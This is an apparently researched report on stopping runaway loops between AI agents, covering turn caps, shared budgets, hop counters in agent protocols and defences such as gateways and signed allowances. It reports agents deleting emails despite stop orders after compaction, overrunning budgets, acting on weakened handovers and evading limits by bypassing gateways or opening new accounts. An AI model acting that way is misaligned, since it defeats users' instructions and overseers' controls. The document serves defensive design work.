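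Automatic retries can accidentally defeat a turn cap. In the forum post *Gracefully handling GraphRecursionError from subgraphs*, a developer asks how a parent agent can catch the error when its sub-agent reaches the recursion limit, and perhaps retry with different settings. A retry makes sense if the sub-agent was making progress or hit the limit by chance. If it was stuck in a loop, each retry lets the loop run up to the full limit again, so the parent needs its own cap on retries.

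### A counter that restarts at each handover

Two agents can also pass work back and forth forever without either exceeding its cap. Suppose the writing agent needs four model calls to produce a draft, the reviewing agent needs three to reject it, and each has a cap of 10 calls per run. If every handover starts a new run, both counts return to zero each time. After 1,000 runs, the agents have made 3,500 model calls, and neither has made more than four in a run.

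This can easily happen with the OpenAI Agents SDK, because it treats one run as one turn of a chat. A user writes, one or more agents work on an answer, and the program starts another run when the user writes again. Each run gets a fresh allowance of calls, which is reasonable when a person asks a new question, but the allowance is also renewed for each reply when another agent writes the messages. The SDK's own handoffs avoid the problem by keeping both agents in the same run. With the default cap of 10, that run would stop during the second draft, after 4 + 3 + 3 calls.

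A shared budget repairs the loop between separate runs. The program that receives the original request creates a record with, say, 30 model calls. Each agent passes the record's identifier to the next, and the software subtracts one from the record before every call:

| Run | Agent | Calls in this run | Calls so far | Left in the shared budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Writer | 4 | 4 | 26 |
| 2 | Reviewer | 3 | 7 | 23 |
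| 3 | Writer | 4 | 11 | 19 |
| 4 | Reviewer | 3 | 14 | 16 |
| 5 | Writer | 4 | 18 | 12 |
| 6 | Reviewer | 3 | 21 | 9 |
| 7 | Writer | 4 | 25 | 5 |
| 8 | Reviewer | 3 | 28 | 2 |
| 9 | Writer | 2, then stops | 30 | 0 |

The software has to check the remaining allowance and subtract from it in one indivisible operation. Otherwise, two agents working in parallel can both see that one call is left and both use it. Any scheduled job that an agent creates has to draw on the same record. *When Agents Do Not Stop* similarly recommends that frameworks provide default budgets and carry them along the whole path that can repeat. Agents that cannot share a record can divide the allowance instead, as engineers proposed for forked phone calls.

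LangChain's thread limit is a partial fix that only one of the two agents needs to use. If the writing agent keeps the whole exchange in one thread with a limit of 20 model calls, it stops after five drafts, whatever the reviewing agent does. A vacation program that remembers whom it has replied to works in much the same way. But the count restarts if each handover opens a new thread.

Software can also pass a counter along with the work. Bubble, a platform for building apps without writing code, lets programmers limit how many times in a row workflows schedule themselves or each other. According to Bubble's *Infinite recursion protection*, the depth count carries over from each workflow to the ones it schedules, so with a maximum of 10, two workflows that keep scheduling each other stop at a depth of 10. Like a hop limit, the depth count does not restrict the total number of workflows. If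 one workflow schedules 1,000 others directly, they all have a depth of 1.

### What happens at the limit

An error at the turn cap clearly signals to the calling program that the task is unfinished, but the program may lose the work done so far. In *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, a developer using OpenAI's kit could not retrieve either a final answer or the last tool result, although the agent seemed to have completed part of the task. Catching the error and allowing one more round of tool calls produced the same error. nirgi had a similar worry about LangGraph, and the reply suggested saving the agent's state after each super-step so that the messages and tool results remain when the run stops. The formatted answer that nirgi wanted would still be missing, because the agent writes it only at the end.

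Another option is to return a fixed message. In *Max Iterations*, an early LangChain example, a prompt makes an agent keep calling a tool that rejects every request. With a cap of two iterations, the agent returns "Agent stopped due to max iterations." OpenAI's kit lets programmers supply their own message, and OpenAI's example message asks the user to narrow the request.

A fixed message suits a person but may not stop a conversation between agents. An agent asked to narrow its question may do so and send a new message, which starts another run. The stop notice then keeps the loop going, as error messages do between faulty time servers. A developer can avoid this by giving each stop notice an origin marker and making sure that agents do not answer it.

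A program can instead force a final answer. LangChain's early software had a setting that made one last model call to write an answer after the agent reached its limit. *POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues, 2026) uses a forced answer in a procedure for finding out why a group of agents failed at a task. The agents question each other about what happened, and each can make at most eight model calls before it has to vote on the cause. Each agent goes through the questioning once, so the caps add up rather than multiply, and the largest groups tested, which had 12 agents, can make at most 96 calls during the questioning.

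Cutting that discussion short probably does little harm. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that agents identified causes more accurately when they assessed the failure and voted without sharing their assessments or questioning each other. A vote is also easy to force, since an uncertain vote is still usable. But a half-finished change to a program may be worse than no change, and a forced report on it can look like a report on finished work, so the software should attach a note that the limit ended the run.

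LangChain's tool-call cap normally blocks further tool calls but lets the agent continue, so the agent can write up what it has found. But the agent can also keep requesting the blocked tool, and each attempt takes another model call, so this method also needs a cap on model calls.

Finally, the program can pause and ask a person, who can review the work and decide whether to continue. OpenAI's kit can pause a run for approval and resume it later. In LangGraph, a program that has saved its state can continue a stopped run with a higher limit. The reply to nirgi shows a run that stops at 50 super-steps and resumes with a limit of 200. If Ash and Flux had needed approval after every 100 messages, their owner could have stopped the relay much sooner. However, somebody has to be available, and a job that pauses at midnight may wait until morning. A person who receives dozens of requests a day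 may also start approving them without looking.

### How high to set a cap

A low cap stops loops early but also cuts off useful work. LangChain says that a complex graph can reach the default of 25 without being in a loop, and its example raises the limit to 1,000. With that setting, a loop between two steps would run 40 times as long before it stopped.

Programmers may also work around a tight limit. Cloudflare's Workflows service, which runs long programs made of many steps, used to allow 1,024 steps per run. *Workflows step limit increased to 25,000 steps per instance* (2026) announced a new default of 10,000 for paying customers, who can raise it to 25,000. Cloudflare said long jobs would no longer need the added complexity of workflows that call themselves or start child workflows. Splitting a job this way gives each part its own count, so a strict cap on one run can make the total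 harder to control.

The forum reply to nirgi recommends two kinds of limit. The programmer sets caps on model and tool calls according to what the task should cost, and sets the recursion limit five to ten times higher than the longest expected run, so that it catches only serious faults. The reply's example allows 15 model calls, 60 tool calls and 200 super-steps. The programmer can also add a limit on time or tokens. A token limit tracks cost more closely than a turn cap, because later calls in a long conversation usually cost more.

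An agent can use its turns better if it knows how many are left. LangGraph lets a program read the step count during a run, so it can switch from gathering information to writing an answer a few steps before the limit. A programmer can also tell the model how many calls remain, which may help it plan. However, a model that knows few calls remain may settle for a poor answer, and premature agreement is already common in failed runs. The software still has to enforce the cap, because an agent may decide to stop and then keep responding, as Ash did.

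## Carrying counters and origin markers between organisations' agents

Suppose a retailer's purchasing agent negotiates with a supplier's sales agent. Each company caps its agent's turns per run, but the count restarts with every new run, as it did for the writing and reviewing agents, and the messages between the companies carry no count. The negotiation can therefore go on for weeks without either agent exceeding its cap.

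Neither company can see the other's cap. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* describes how one agent delegates work to another, and lists "Opaque Execution" among its principles, meaning that agents can work together without revealing their plans or tools. This protects trade secrets, but it also leaves a company with no standard way to learn how many calls the other agent has left. A shared budget record works well inside one company, but between companies, one would have to run it and all the others would have to trust it. The alternative is to put the numbers in the messages.

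### Why email's main rule does not carry over

Agents can't follow email's rule against answering automatic messages, any more than two calendar programs arranging a meeting can. A sales agent, for example, exists partly to answer purchasing agents. A marker that only identifies a message as machine-written doesn't help, since every message in the negotiation would have it. The marker has to show the receiver how many automatic messages have been exchanged since a person last took part. A sales agent could then answer the third message and refer the three-hundredth to a member of staff.

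A2A messages have a field that gives the sender's role as "user" or "agent". Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for version 1 of the protocol, defines "user" as the side that sends the request. When a purchasing agent contacts a sales agent, its messages have the role "user" although no person wrote them, so the field does not show whether a message is automated.

### What the current protocols define

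A2A's message format has no hop limit, delegation count or field for detecting loops. It has a context identifier for the conversation, but this may not be carried through a second hop. MuleSoft's *Using A2A Protocol in Agent Networks* explains that in its product each broker (an agent that passes work to others) creates a new context identifier for the requests it receives. If the work comes back to the first broker through two others, the first broker will not recognise the identifier.

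The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools such as databases. Its July 2026 revision removed sessions and the identifier that linked the calls in each one (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A server that needs to remember earlier calls can issue a handle, a reference that the agent includes in later calls. The sample request in the revision's announcement includes the calling program's name and version, but no hop count or conversation identifier (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Loops can still pass through MCP because the program behind a tool may itself be an agent.

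Several engineers have proposed further standards to the IETF. Teodor (2026), in *Problem Statement*, counted more than thirty individual drafts on agents in 2025 and 2026. Anyone can submit an individual draft, which carries no IETF endorsement and expires after six months unless the author renews it.

*Agentic AI Use Cases and Requirements* (Reddy, Sarker and Yao, 2026) describes agents that delegate to other agents, which may delegate again. Its requirements for these chains preserve the identity of whoever authorised the task but include no hop limit or loop detection. In another use case, a coordinator sends a problem to a group of agents and repeats the round until they agree. The requirements for that case set no maximum number of rounds.

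In *AI Agent Interoperable Protocol Framework (AIPF)*, Sarker, Reddy and colleagues (2026) ask for hop limits only for directories that pass listings of agents to one another. For conversations, they require a stable session identifier and a way to cancel a task and everything delegated from it. Cancellation can end a loop once somebody has noticed it.

Hood (2026), in *Agent Transfer Protocol (AGTP)*, reserves a TTL header for a later version, but it would hold the longest acceptable wait for a response, in milliseconds, rather than a hop count. In Model Context Protocol's *2026 07 28 release candidate* (2026), the "ttlMs" field is also a time limit, in this case on how long a client may keep a copy of a server's list of tools.

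Hood's rules for permissions may accidentally limit the length of a delegation chain. An agent that delegates a task must grant a "strict subset" of its own permissions, so an agent with five separate permissions can pass on at most four, the next agent at most three, and after five handovers none are left. Reddy and colleagues require only that permissions do not grow, so a chain under their rule could continue forever. Neither rule restricts replies.

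One product for connecting a single organisation's agents has a working depth counter. Solace's *Agent-to-Agent Protocol* adds a "callDepth" value to its version of A2A. The delegating agent sets the value, and each agent has a limit on it. A trace identifier stays the same throughout the task.

| Protocol or draft | Hop limit or depth count for messages | Conversation identifier | Loop detection |
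|---|---|---|---|
| A2A, version 1 | None in the message format | Context identifier, which may change at each hop | None in the message format |
| MCP, July 2026 | None in the sample request | Session identifier removed | None in the sample request |
| Reddy and colleagues | None in the requirements for delegation chains | Persistent session identifier | None in the requirements for delegation chains |
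| Sarker and colleagues | None, except between directories | Stable session identifier | None |
| Hood | None among the headers | Optional session and task identifiers | None among the headers |
| Solace | Depth count with a limit for each agent | Context and trace identifiers | Through the depth limit |

On 23 July 2026, engineers met in Vienna to discuss a possible IETF working group called agentproto. Draft minutes from the IETF (2026) list loop detection among the requirements for a proposed session layer, which would keep track of a conversation among several agents, but they record no method for it. In a show of hands, participants favoured forming a group by 154 to 51, but only 38 thought the initial scope was correct, while 124 did not.

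Brian Trammell pointed out at the meeting that software made of many small services already passes a trace identifier along with each call, but that this works only in closed environments. Mark Nottingham, a co-author of the CDN-Loop standard, asked why the protocol should manage context when the programs at each end could do so. They could in a loop between two agents, since either can count the messages it has answered. But if a request returns through a third company, the first agent needs something in the message to connect it with the original.

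### An illustrative design

The design below is an illustration and not part of any protocol. It adds four fields to each message between companies:

- A conversation identifier, which is a random number that every agent copies into its replies and into any requests it makes for the same job.
- An allowance, which is the number of further messages that the receiver and everyone it involves may send.
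- A path record, to which a company adds its label when it sends a request to another company. Replies add nothing.
- An origin marker, which is zero if a person wrote or approved the message, and otherwise one more than in the message before it.

The allowance works as both a hop limit and a budget. Sending a message uses one unit, and the remaining units travel with the message. An agent that sends several requests at once uses one unit for each and divides the rest among them, keeping enough for its own reply. Replies return any unused units. No agent creates units, so a starting allowance of 20 permits at most 20 messages, however the work branches.

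In a reply loop between a purchasing agent and a sales agent, the first message carries an allowance of 19, the reply carries 18, and the twentieth message carries 0. The purchasing agent cannot answer that message, so its software pauses and notifies the owner. The path record is not used, because the two agents are only replying to each other.

Suppose travel company A asks airline B for a booking, B passes the request to agency C, and C passes it back to A. Each organisation adds its label to the path record, so the record reads "A, B, C" when the request returns to A. A finds its own label and refuses the request. The refusal travels back through C and B, bringing the total to six messages and leaving A with 14 units to try another airline. Without this check, the request would make more than six laps before the allowance ran out.

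Fan-out uses the allowance more quickly. A asks three suppliers for quotes, which uses 3 units, and divides the remaining 17 among them as 6, 6 and 5. Each supplier consults two other companies, receives two answers and replies to A, which takes 5 messages. The whole job takes 3 + 3 × 5 = 18 messages, and 2 units return to A. If the six consulted companies also wanted to ask others, they would have too few units and would need to send back incomplete answers.

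| Exchange, with a starting allowance of 20 | What ends it | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents that always reply | The allowance | 20 |
| Three-company circle, with a check of the path record | A's own label | 6, including refusals |
| Three-company circle, without the check | The allowance | 20 |
| Three suppliers that each consult two companies | The work is finished | 18 |
| Every agent contacts three more, allowance divided | The allowance | At most 20 |
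| Every agent contacts three more, allowance copied whole | The allowance | About 5.2 billion requests |

Companies could add counters and origin markers to A2A without changing the protocol. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) explains that an agent can declare an extension, whose data then travels in the message's metadata. If the agent marks the extension as required, its clients must support it. AGNTCY repeats the protocol's warning that agents should treat extension data from outside parties as untrusted.

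The software around the language model has to copy and lower the allowance, because the model might forget to or might subtract incorrectly. MCP's handles would be a poor place to keep the allowance because they pass through the model. The software also has to recognise duplicates. Ghumare's developer guide *A2A v1.0* (2026) notes that A2A allows an agent to deliver the same notification more than once. If the receiver acted on both copies, it would use the same units twice, so it should remember the identifiers of messages it has already handled.

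Programs that relay messages between agents have to copy the fields too. *Framework, Use Cases and Requirements for AI Agent Protocols* (Rosenberg and Jennings, 2025) describes a "passthrough" arrangement in which one agent relays a conversation between a user and another agent. It compares this arrangement to a back-to-back user agent, a type of telephone system that has caused endless loops by resetting the hop limit. Reddy and colleagues describe mediators that translate between protocols, such as A2A and MCP. If the second protocol has no field for the hop limit, the mediator would have to store the value and restore it when the answer returns.

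### How much to allow

Engineers could set a default limit for Internet packets by doubling the longest known path, but a negotiation between agents has no comparable length. Two agents may agree on a delivery date in four messages, while a coordinator that consults five agents over ten rounds needs 100 (one to and one from each agent per round), so no single default would suit both.

A large allowance can also lead to disproportionately more computation, since a two-agent loop of 200 messages involves about a hundred times as much rereading as one of 20. For long negotiations, a modest allowance that a person can renew is probably better.

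### What renews the allowance

A scheduled job like Flux's can open new conversations, so a conversation an agent starts by itself should receive only part of the allowance of the job that led to it. A new allowance should require action by a person.

A2A already has a state for tasks awaiting authorisation, which an agent could use when its units run out. Ghumare explains that a client working for another client can pass the authorisation request up the chain. But the approval may not come from a person. Reddy and colleagues allow the agent in charge to decide "autonomously based on policy", and Hood's escalation method can send a problem either to a person or to an agent with more authority. If a program grants every request for more units, the loop continues. The approval would therefore need its own origin marker, and the software would renew the allowance only if that marker were zero.

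It also matters which organisation a participating person works for. Suppose an employee of the supplier joins the negotiation and writes one message. The origin marker should return to zero, because somebody has now looked at the exchange. The allowance should stay as it is, because the supplier's employee has no authority to commit the retailer to another 20 messages. Keeping the two numbers separate allows the marker to reset without renewing the allowance.

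### Names in the path record

A path record can reveal business secrets, such as which companies work together when an airline receives a request marked "A, B, C". Hood warns that a record of delegations would reveal how an organisation's agents are arranged, and reserves a header for such a record without specifying its format. Mail administrators and telephone operators have removed similar information for the same reason.

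A company needs to recognise only its own label, so the labels can be meaningless to everyone else. It could calculate a label from the conversation identifier and a secret key, then repeat the calculation whenever a request arrives. Other companies could not tell who had added the label or recognise the same company in another conversation. They could still count the labels to see how many companies had handled the request. Two suppliers could also compare conversation identifiers and discover that they were bidding for the same job. Creating new identifiers at each hop, as MuleSoft does, avoids this but makes loops harder to detect.

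Auditing may require more openness. Reddy and colleagues want every agent in a chain to be able to identify whoever originally authorised the task. A separate credential could carry this information, so the path record would not have to.

### Proposals for agent identifiers

Several of the drafts try to give agents permanent names. A2A currently relies on an "agent card", a description that an agent publishes at a web address. A digital signature can confirm that the card came from the domain it names. Ghumare cautions that the signature is not enough to decide whether to work with the organisation behind it.

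Teodor criticises names tied to web addresses because an agent's name changes when the agent moves to another host. Agents on laptops or behind company firewalls may have no public address. He would give each agent a permanent virtual address and have a registry track its current location. He acknowledges that anyone who broke into the registry could hijack addresses.

Hood proposes a 256-bit identifier calculated from a document that records the agent's creation, so the identifier stays the same when the agent moves. But by default, an agent just writes its identifier in the header, and the receiver has to fetch and check a signed document to verify it. Hood wrote in June 2026 that the protocol had no production implementations.

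At the Vienna meeting, Naveed Ihsanullah raised a different objection, that sessions end and credentials expire, but an investigator may later need to know who was responsible for an agent's actions. He asked whether the group would treat a lasting owner as a requirement for the standards. An agent's name is of limited use to the victim of a runaway loop unless it leads to someone who can switch the agent off.

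Loop detection can use weaker identifiers than most of these proposals offer. The company that wrote a label in a path record only has to recognise it until the conversation ends. The label should identify the company or service rather than one running copy of an agent, because a copy that restarted under a new name would not recognise its old label. Rate limits need stronger identifiers. Hood recommends a limit for each agent, but warns that an agent could evade it by changing its identifier unless the receiver verifies identities.

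### Who pays

An allowance limits the number of messages, but the cost of each message varies, since one reply may need a single short model call and another an hour of research. Each company normally pays for its own agent's work, so a stranger who sends a request with an allowance of 200 is asking the receiver to pay for up to 100 replies. The receiver should therefore be allowed to lower the number, as a telephone proxy may lower Max-Breadth, but never to raise it.

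Limiting the cost directly would require the companies to agree on prices. Hood reserves a header for a maximum budget but leaves it to a future version, and Ghumare notes that payments belong to a separate protocol that runs beside A2A. Who is billed also depends on whose account the agents use. Rosenberg and Jennings give the example of a travel company's agent that books flights through an airline's agent. The travel company may have an agreement with the airline, or the traveller may have an account there and authorise the agent to use it. In the second case, a loop between the two agents could run up charges for a traveller who controls neither of them.

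A supplier that charges for each request can also have less reason to stop a loop because, unlike a router's owner, it earns money every time the same request returns.

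## How agents lose, remove or ignore the limits, and what still holds

A counter in a message limits a conversation only if it survives the journey and some system acts on it. It can fail in four ways:

- Loss: an agent forwards a message through a chat service that has no field for the allowance, or the software summarises a long conversation and leaves out the instruction to stop after ten replies.
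- Restart: a scheduled job opens a new conversation about the same order, and the count begins again.
- Disregard: the limit is only a sentence in the agent's instructions, and the agent carries on past it.
- Removal: a company deletes the counter from incoming messages because its agent earns money from each exchange.

### Instructions that drop out of a summary

A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once. When a long job approaches that limit, the agent's software usually has a model summarize the job so far, discards the older text and works from the summary. Engineers call this compaction. If the summary leaves out an instruction, the agent continues without it.

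Summer Yue asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest emails to delete or archive, but to do nothing until told to. This had worked with a small test inbox. The real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the agent "lost my original instruction", Yue wrote in a post that Willison reproduced on his weblog. The agent started clearing out old mail and continued despite several orders to stop.

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment based on the incident. The researchers gave an agent a similar task and instruction, let the conversation grow past 100,000 tokens, and then told the agent to continue without giving it permission to delete anything. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted anything before compaction. Afterwards it deleted emails in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had dropped the instruction. When the researchers repeated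 the instruction after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions, so restoring the instruction did not guarantee that the agent would obey it. In a broader test of several ways to shorten conversations, an average of 17% of such instructions survived.

Repeated compaction makes the loss worse, because each summary builds on the one before. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents long programming tasks with three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Models differed widely, with Claude Opus 4.6 omitting about half a rule per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex omitting 2.73.

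Salle and colleagues also examined 269 instructions from 44 real coding sessions. The summaries lost 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. An instruction such as "stop after ten replies" is among the kinds lost more often. An agent can often work out from its own files what it is building, but it can't work out from them when to stop writing to a supplier.

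Where a developer puts a rule strongly affects whether agents still follow it after compaction. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave agents the same rules through different channels. Compaction did not increase violations when the rule was in the system message, a block of instructions that the software keeps out of the summary. Violations rose by 50 percentage points when the rule came as a user's instruction, and by 45 points when it was an entry in the agent's memory. In Chen's wider test, agents broke a $100 spending limit 43 points more often after compaction.

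Software can copy the rules back into the conversation after each summary. In Chen's main test, this took about 47 tokens and reduced violations to zero. Wang and colleagues used a separate program to find a user's standing instructions and attach them to the summary. This preserved more than 90% of the instructions.

### Limits that weaken as agents pass them on

An agent can also pass on a limit in words that weaken it. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines tasks in which one agent correctly found that an approval was missing and another agent had to act on a written handover. In one example, the handover mentioned the missing approval but called it a formality, and the second agent asked to send the document anyway.

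In tests with a set of weakened handovers, the second agent chose a forbidden action in 85% of runs. This fell to zero when the researchers added four facts: that the work had to stop, what was missing, who could supply it, and what to do in the meantime. The rate stayed at zero when they left out any one of the last three facts, but rose to 7% without the explicit order to stop. A message about an exhausted allowance should therefore include an explicit order to stop as well as the fact that no units are left.

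Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, come closest to testing a counter that the models themselves copy. They passed claims along chains of five agents, and each claim carried a record of its source, its evidence, the agents that had handled it and the number of transmissions. When all five agents used the same small open model, between 84% and 94% of the outputs at each stage had a complete record. If the failures were independent, only about 60% of records would survive all five stages intact. In a chain of five different models, four produced complete records almost every time, and the fifth, a Mistral model, did so 64.6% of the time.

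These figures cover the whole record, so the transmission count alone may have had fewer errors, and larger models would probably make fewer mistakes. Even so, the figures support leaving the count to ordinary code.

### Labels that platforms strip out

Origin markers on pictures and videos can also be lost in transit. Many companies support Content Credentials, a standard for signed data that records how a file was made. For *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), Washington Post reporters made a video with OpenAI's Sora, checked that it had the marker, and posted it on eight platforms. All eight removed the marker. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was altered or synthetic, in a description they had to click to see. Several of the platforms' owners helped run the group behind the standard.

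A later audit by the publication Indicator found some improvement. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of the AI-generated items posted there, while Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. Some of the failures happened before the images were posted, since Meta's own image generator did not seem to add the marker.

A signed marker can be lost without an attack. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) gives the example of a screenshot, which copies the picture but not the signed data attached to it. It suggests adding a watermark, a hidden signal in the picture itself, that can point back to the lost record. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) applies a similar idea to text. Agents choose their words in a pattern that an auditor with the right records can detect later. The pattern survives moderate editing, but heavier rewriting gradually erases it, so an agent that summarises or paraphrases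 a message may remove it.

### Restart, disregard and removal

Telephone systems that reset the hop limit have caused outages, and a scheduled job like Flux's can reset an agent's turn cap in the same way.

*Agent in a Bottle* (Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues, 2026) directly measured how agents disregard limits. It gave them large data-processing jobs with a budget of 5 million tokens. The agents could check how much was left, and their instructions warned that the software would end the run at the limit. Even so, the software stopped 21 of 60 runs at the limit, and eight of these had not delivered the required file. In one run, GPT 5.6 Sol noted that it should monitor the budget, then started a script that made thousands of model calls and soon used up the rest.

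Poor estimates explain part of this. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked five models at each step of a task how much more they would need to spend. In all 20 combinations of model and task, the models guessed too low more often than too high. In runs that eventually failed, they still mostly expected to succeed after using 60% of the budget. An agent may therefore exceed a limit it intends to keep. The estimates still have some value. Stopping a run when the model judged the task impossible saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

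The clearest evidence of deliberate removal is that telephone operators have reset hop counts for privacy and customers of web delivery networks have deleted loop markers. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) reports that, after the same refusal of more budget, agents respected the limit in some runs and not in others. There seems to be no reported case of an agent deleting a hop count to keep a conversation going, but this is weak reassurance because few agents have one.

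### Counting in a gateway

The most direct defence is to keep the count where the model can't change it. Suppose all messages to and from a company's agents pass through a message gateway, a program with its own database. When an agent tries to send a message, the gateway looks up the job, checks that units remain, subtracts one, writes the new number into the header and sends the message. The model writes only the text, so compaction cannot erase the number, and even an agent that ignores its instructions cannot send messages once the job's units run out.

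*Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes limits of this kind on six quantities, including delegation depth, the number of irreversible effects and the cost of computation. The software sets the limits at the start of a session and tracks them. The agent cannot negotiate them, and they can only fall as one agent delegates to another.

Arithmetic errors can also defeat a limit. *Concordat* (2026) describes software that deducts each model response and tool call from a budget and limits the length of the next response to the tokens that remain. When an agent hands work to a helper, it also hands over part of its budget, and the software subtracts that amount from the agent's own. An early version accepted negative amounts, so an agent with 20 units could give a helper −5 and have 25 left. The developers fixed this in the next version.

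A system should also check an agent's budget before each model call. *Token Budgets* (2026) catalogues 63 incidents of agents overrunning their budgets. It also tests a program that estimates the size of each call and refuses any that would exceed the budget. A simple estimation method set aside too little for prompts that included tool descriptions, but a version that measured the entire request refused calls before they overran the budget.

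A gateway works only if all of the agent's messages have to pass through it. An agent that can run commands on its own machine may be able to open an email account that bypasses the gateway. The gateway also has to attach the count to the job or its owner, not to a single conversation. Whoever runs the gateway can switch it off, so it protects a company from its own agents better than it protects outsiders from that company.

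A hard stop can waste good work. Sonthalia and colleagues repeated the 21 stopped runs without enforcing the limit. On a task of detecting AI-written text, Claude Opus 5's average score rose from 0.713 to 0.929, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A gateway could reduce this waste by reserving a few units for a final report.

### Allowances that a holder can only reduce

Once a message leaves the company, the next organisation can change its hop limit. An ordinary signature can prevent an increase, but it also prevents the reductions that a hop limit needs. Macaroons, a kind of digital permit that Birgisson and colleagues introduced in 2014, solve this problem because anyone who holds one can add restrictions without contacting the issuer, but cannot remove any. According to *AIP* (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed delegation permits for AI agents based on macaroons.

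Macaroons rely on a calculation called HMAC, which combines a key and a piece of text into a short code. Nobody can produce the code without the key, or work backwards from the code to the key. *CAPMAS* (2026) describes how each code becomes the key for the next. Applied to a message allowance, the steps could be:

1. A supplier has a secret key K. It calculates s0 = HMAC(K, "job 123") and then s1 = HMAC(s0, "at most 20 messages"). It gives a retailer's agent the two pieces of text and s1.
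2. The retailer's agent passes part of the job to a shipping agent and wants to allow it only 8 messages. It calculates s2 = HMAC(s1, "at most 8 messages") and passes on all three pieces of text with s2, but keeps s1 to itself.
3. The shipping agent writes to the supplier and attaches the permit. The supplier starts from K, repeats the three calculations and compares the result with s2. If they match, it applies every restriction, so the limit is 8.

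If the shipping agent deletes the last line, it needs s1 to match the remaining text, but it cannot recover s1 from s2. It can add "at most 100 messages", but the limit of 8 still applies.

The signature prevents a holder from raising the permit's limit, but not from copying the permit. The retailer's agent could give the same permit for 8 messages to ten helpers, which would allow 80 messages if the supplier checked each helper separately. The supplier therefore has to keep a running total for job 123 across all helpers.

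Checking a macaroon also requires the secret key, and anyone who has the key can issue new permits. *AIP* therefore recommends macaroons for simple cases within one organisation, where the issuer can trust everyone who checks them. Between companies, it is more natural for the receiver to issue the permit, as the supplier does here, because it can then check its own permits without sharing the key. In a job involving several companies, each would issue permits for the messages it is willing to answer, and no single permit would cover the whole job.

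A message that loses its hop count looks new, so the loop continues. Under this arrangement, losing the permit stops the exchange, because the sender no longer has a right to an answer. The sender therefore has an incentive to keep the permit and to choose intermediaries that preserve it.

### What a receiver can do alone

A receiver can refuse any message without a valid marker, but at first this would block nearly everyone, including people who write their own messages. If the marker had to pass through platforms like those The Washington Post tested, it would also block senders who had marked their messages correctly.

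A milder option is to slow unmarked messages. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* that Meta has adopted a comparable policy. Facebook and Instagram limit the reach of realistic AI-generated content that lacks a label, and the creator can add the label or ask for a review. Meta first has to detect that the content came from AI, which is harder than checking a message for a missing header field.

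For example, a receiver could wait one minute before its first reply to an unmarked sender, two before the second and four before the third, doubling each time. After n replies, the delays add up to 2^n − 1 minutes. A person who writes once would hardly notice the delay, but it would limit a loop to at most 13 replies in its first week, compared with about 60,000 at one reply every ten seconds. However, if markers are unsigned, a sender can forge one to avoid the delay.

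Reply memory needs no marker. An agent's software can count the automatic replies it has sent to each organisation since a person last took part, and refer the exchange to staff after, say, 30. The count belongs in an ordinary database, because a note in the model's context could be lost at the next compaction. Counting by organisation means that ten new conversations with the same retailer add to one total. The method also ends a forwarding loop through three companies, since each company receives a growing number of requests from its neighbour.

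It requires some knowledge of who is writing, and counting by domain is safer than counting by address. A limit that suits a small customer may be far too low for a large one that places hundreds of orders a day.

### A budget with an owner

A budget for an accountable owner covers activity that no single receiver can see. Every agent, scheduled job and account that a person or company starts draws on the same budget, so starting a new conversation does not increase it. In *Bounded Agents*, each chain of delegation begins with a human, whose authority and limits pass down to the agents, so the software can trace a helper's spending to the person who started the job.

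The budget is safest with someone other than the agent, such as the company that sells the model calls, which can refuse further calls. This arrangement won't stop an owner who is willing to pay for the loop, but it ensures that the owner is billed and that recipients of the messages have someone to complain to.

| Defence | Loss | Restart | Disregard | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count in the sender's gateway | Stops it until the message leaves the company | Stops it if the count belongs to the job or owner | Stops it | Stops the agent, but not the gateway's owner |
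| Signed allowance with a running total | Ends the exchange | Stops it if the issuer limits new permits | Stops it | Stops it |
| Delay for unmarked messages | Slows the loop | Leaves it | Leaves it | Slows the loop, unless the sender forges a marker |
| Receiver's reply memory | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it until the sender changes identity |
| Owner's budget | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it if an outside party enforces the budget | Leaves an owner who is willing to pay |

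### New accounts

Most of these counts are kept per conversation, account or organisation. An agent that can open new accounts gets a new count each time, and every message it sends may be correctly marked as the first. Neither a path record nor a signed permit helps, because the receiver has no earlier message to connect with the new one. Opening new accounts therefore defeats any scheme that relies only on numbers in the messages.

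The receiver can still limit its total replies. Suppose a sales agent can send 1,000 replies a day. It reserves 800 for known customers and 200 for newcomers, with at most 5 for each newcomer. The per-newcomer limit alone would allow a runaway agent with 1,000 new accounts 5,000 replies a day. The shared limit holds it to 200 and keeps the other 800 available to known customers.

This protection can shut out honest newcomers. The 200 replies are enough for 40 newcomers a day. If 20 honest companies apply alongside the 1,000 false accounts and the sales agent chooses at random, each applicant has about a 4% chance, and on average fewer than one of the 20 gets an answer. The loop uses little of the supplier's computation, but the supplier may lose nearly all its new business while it lasts.

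The receiver therefore needs some sign that is easy to provide for one honest newcomer but hard to provide for a thousand false ones. It could ask for an introduction from an existing customer, a short confirmation by a person, or a refundable deposit. A $2 deposit ties up $2 for an honest company and $2,000 for the owner of the false accounts. Each of these still burdens newcomers. An introduction favours companies that already have connections, and a deposit deters people who only want to ask a price. A sensible receiver would therefore ask for them only when the newcomers' share is nearly full.

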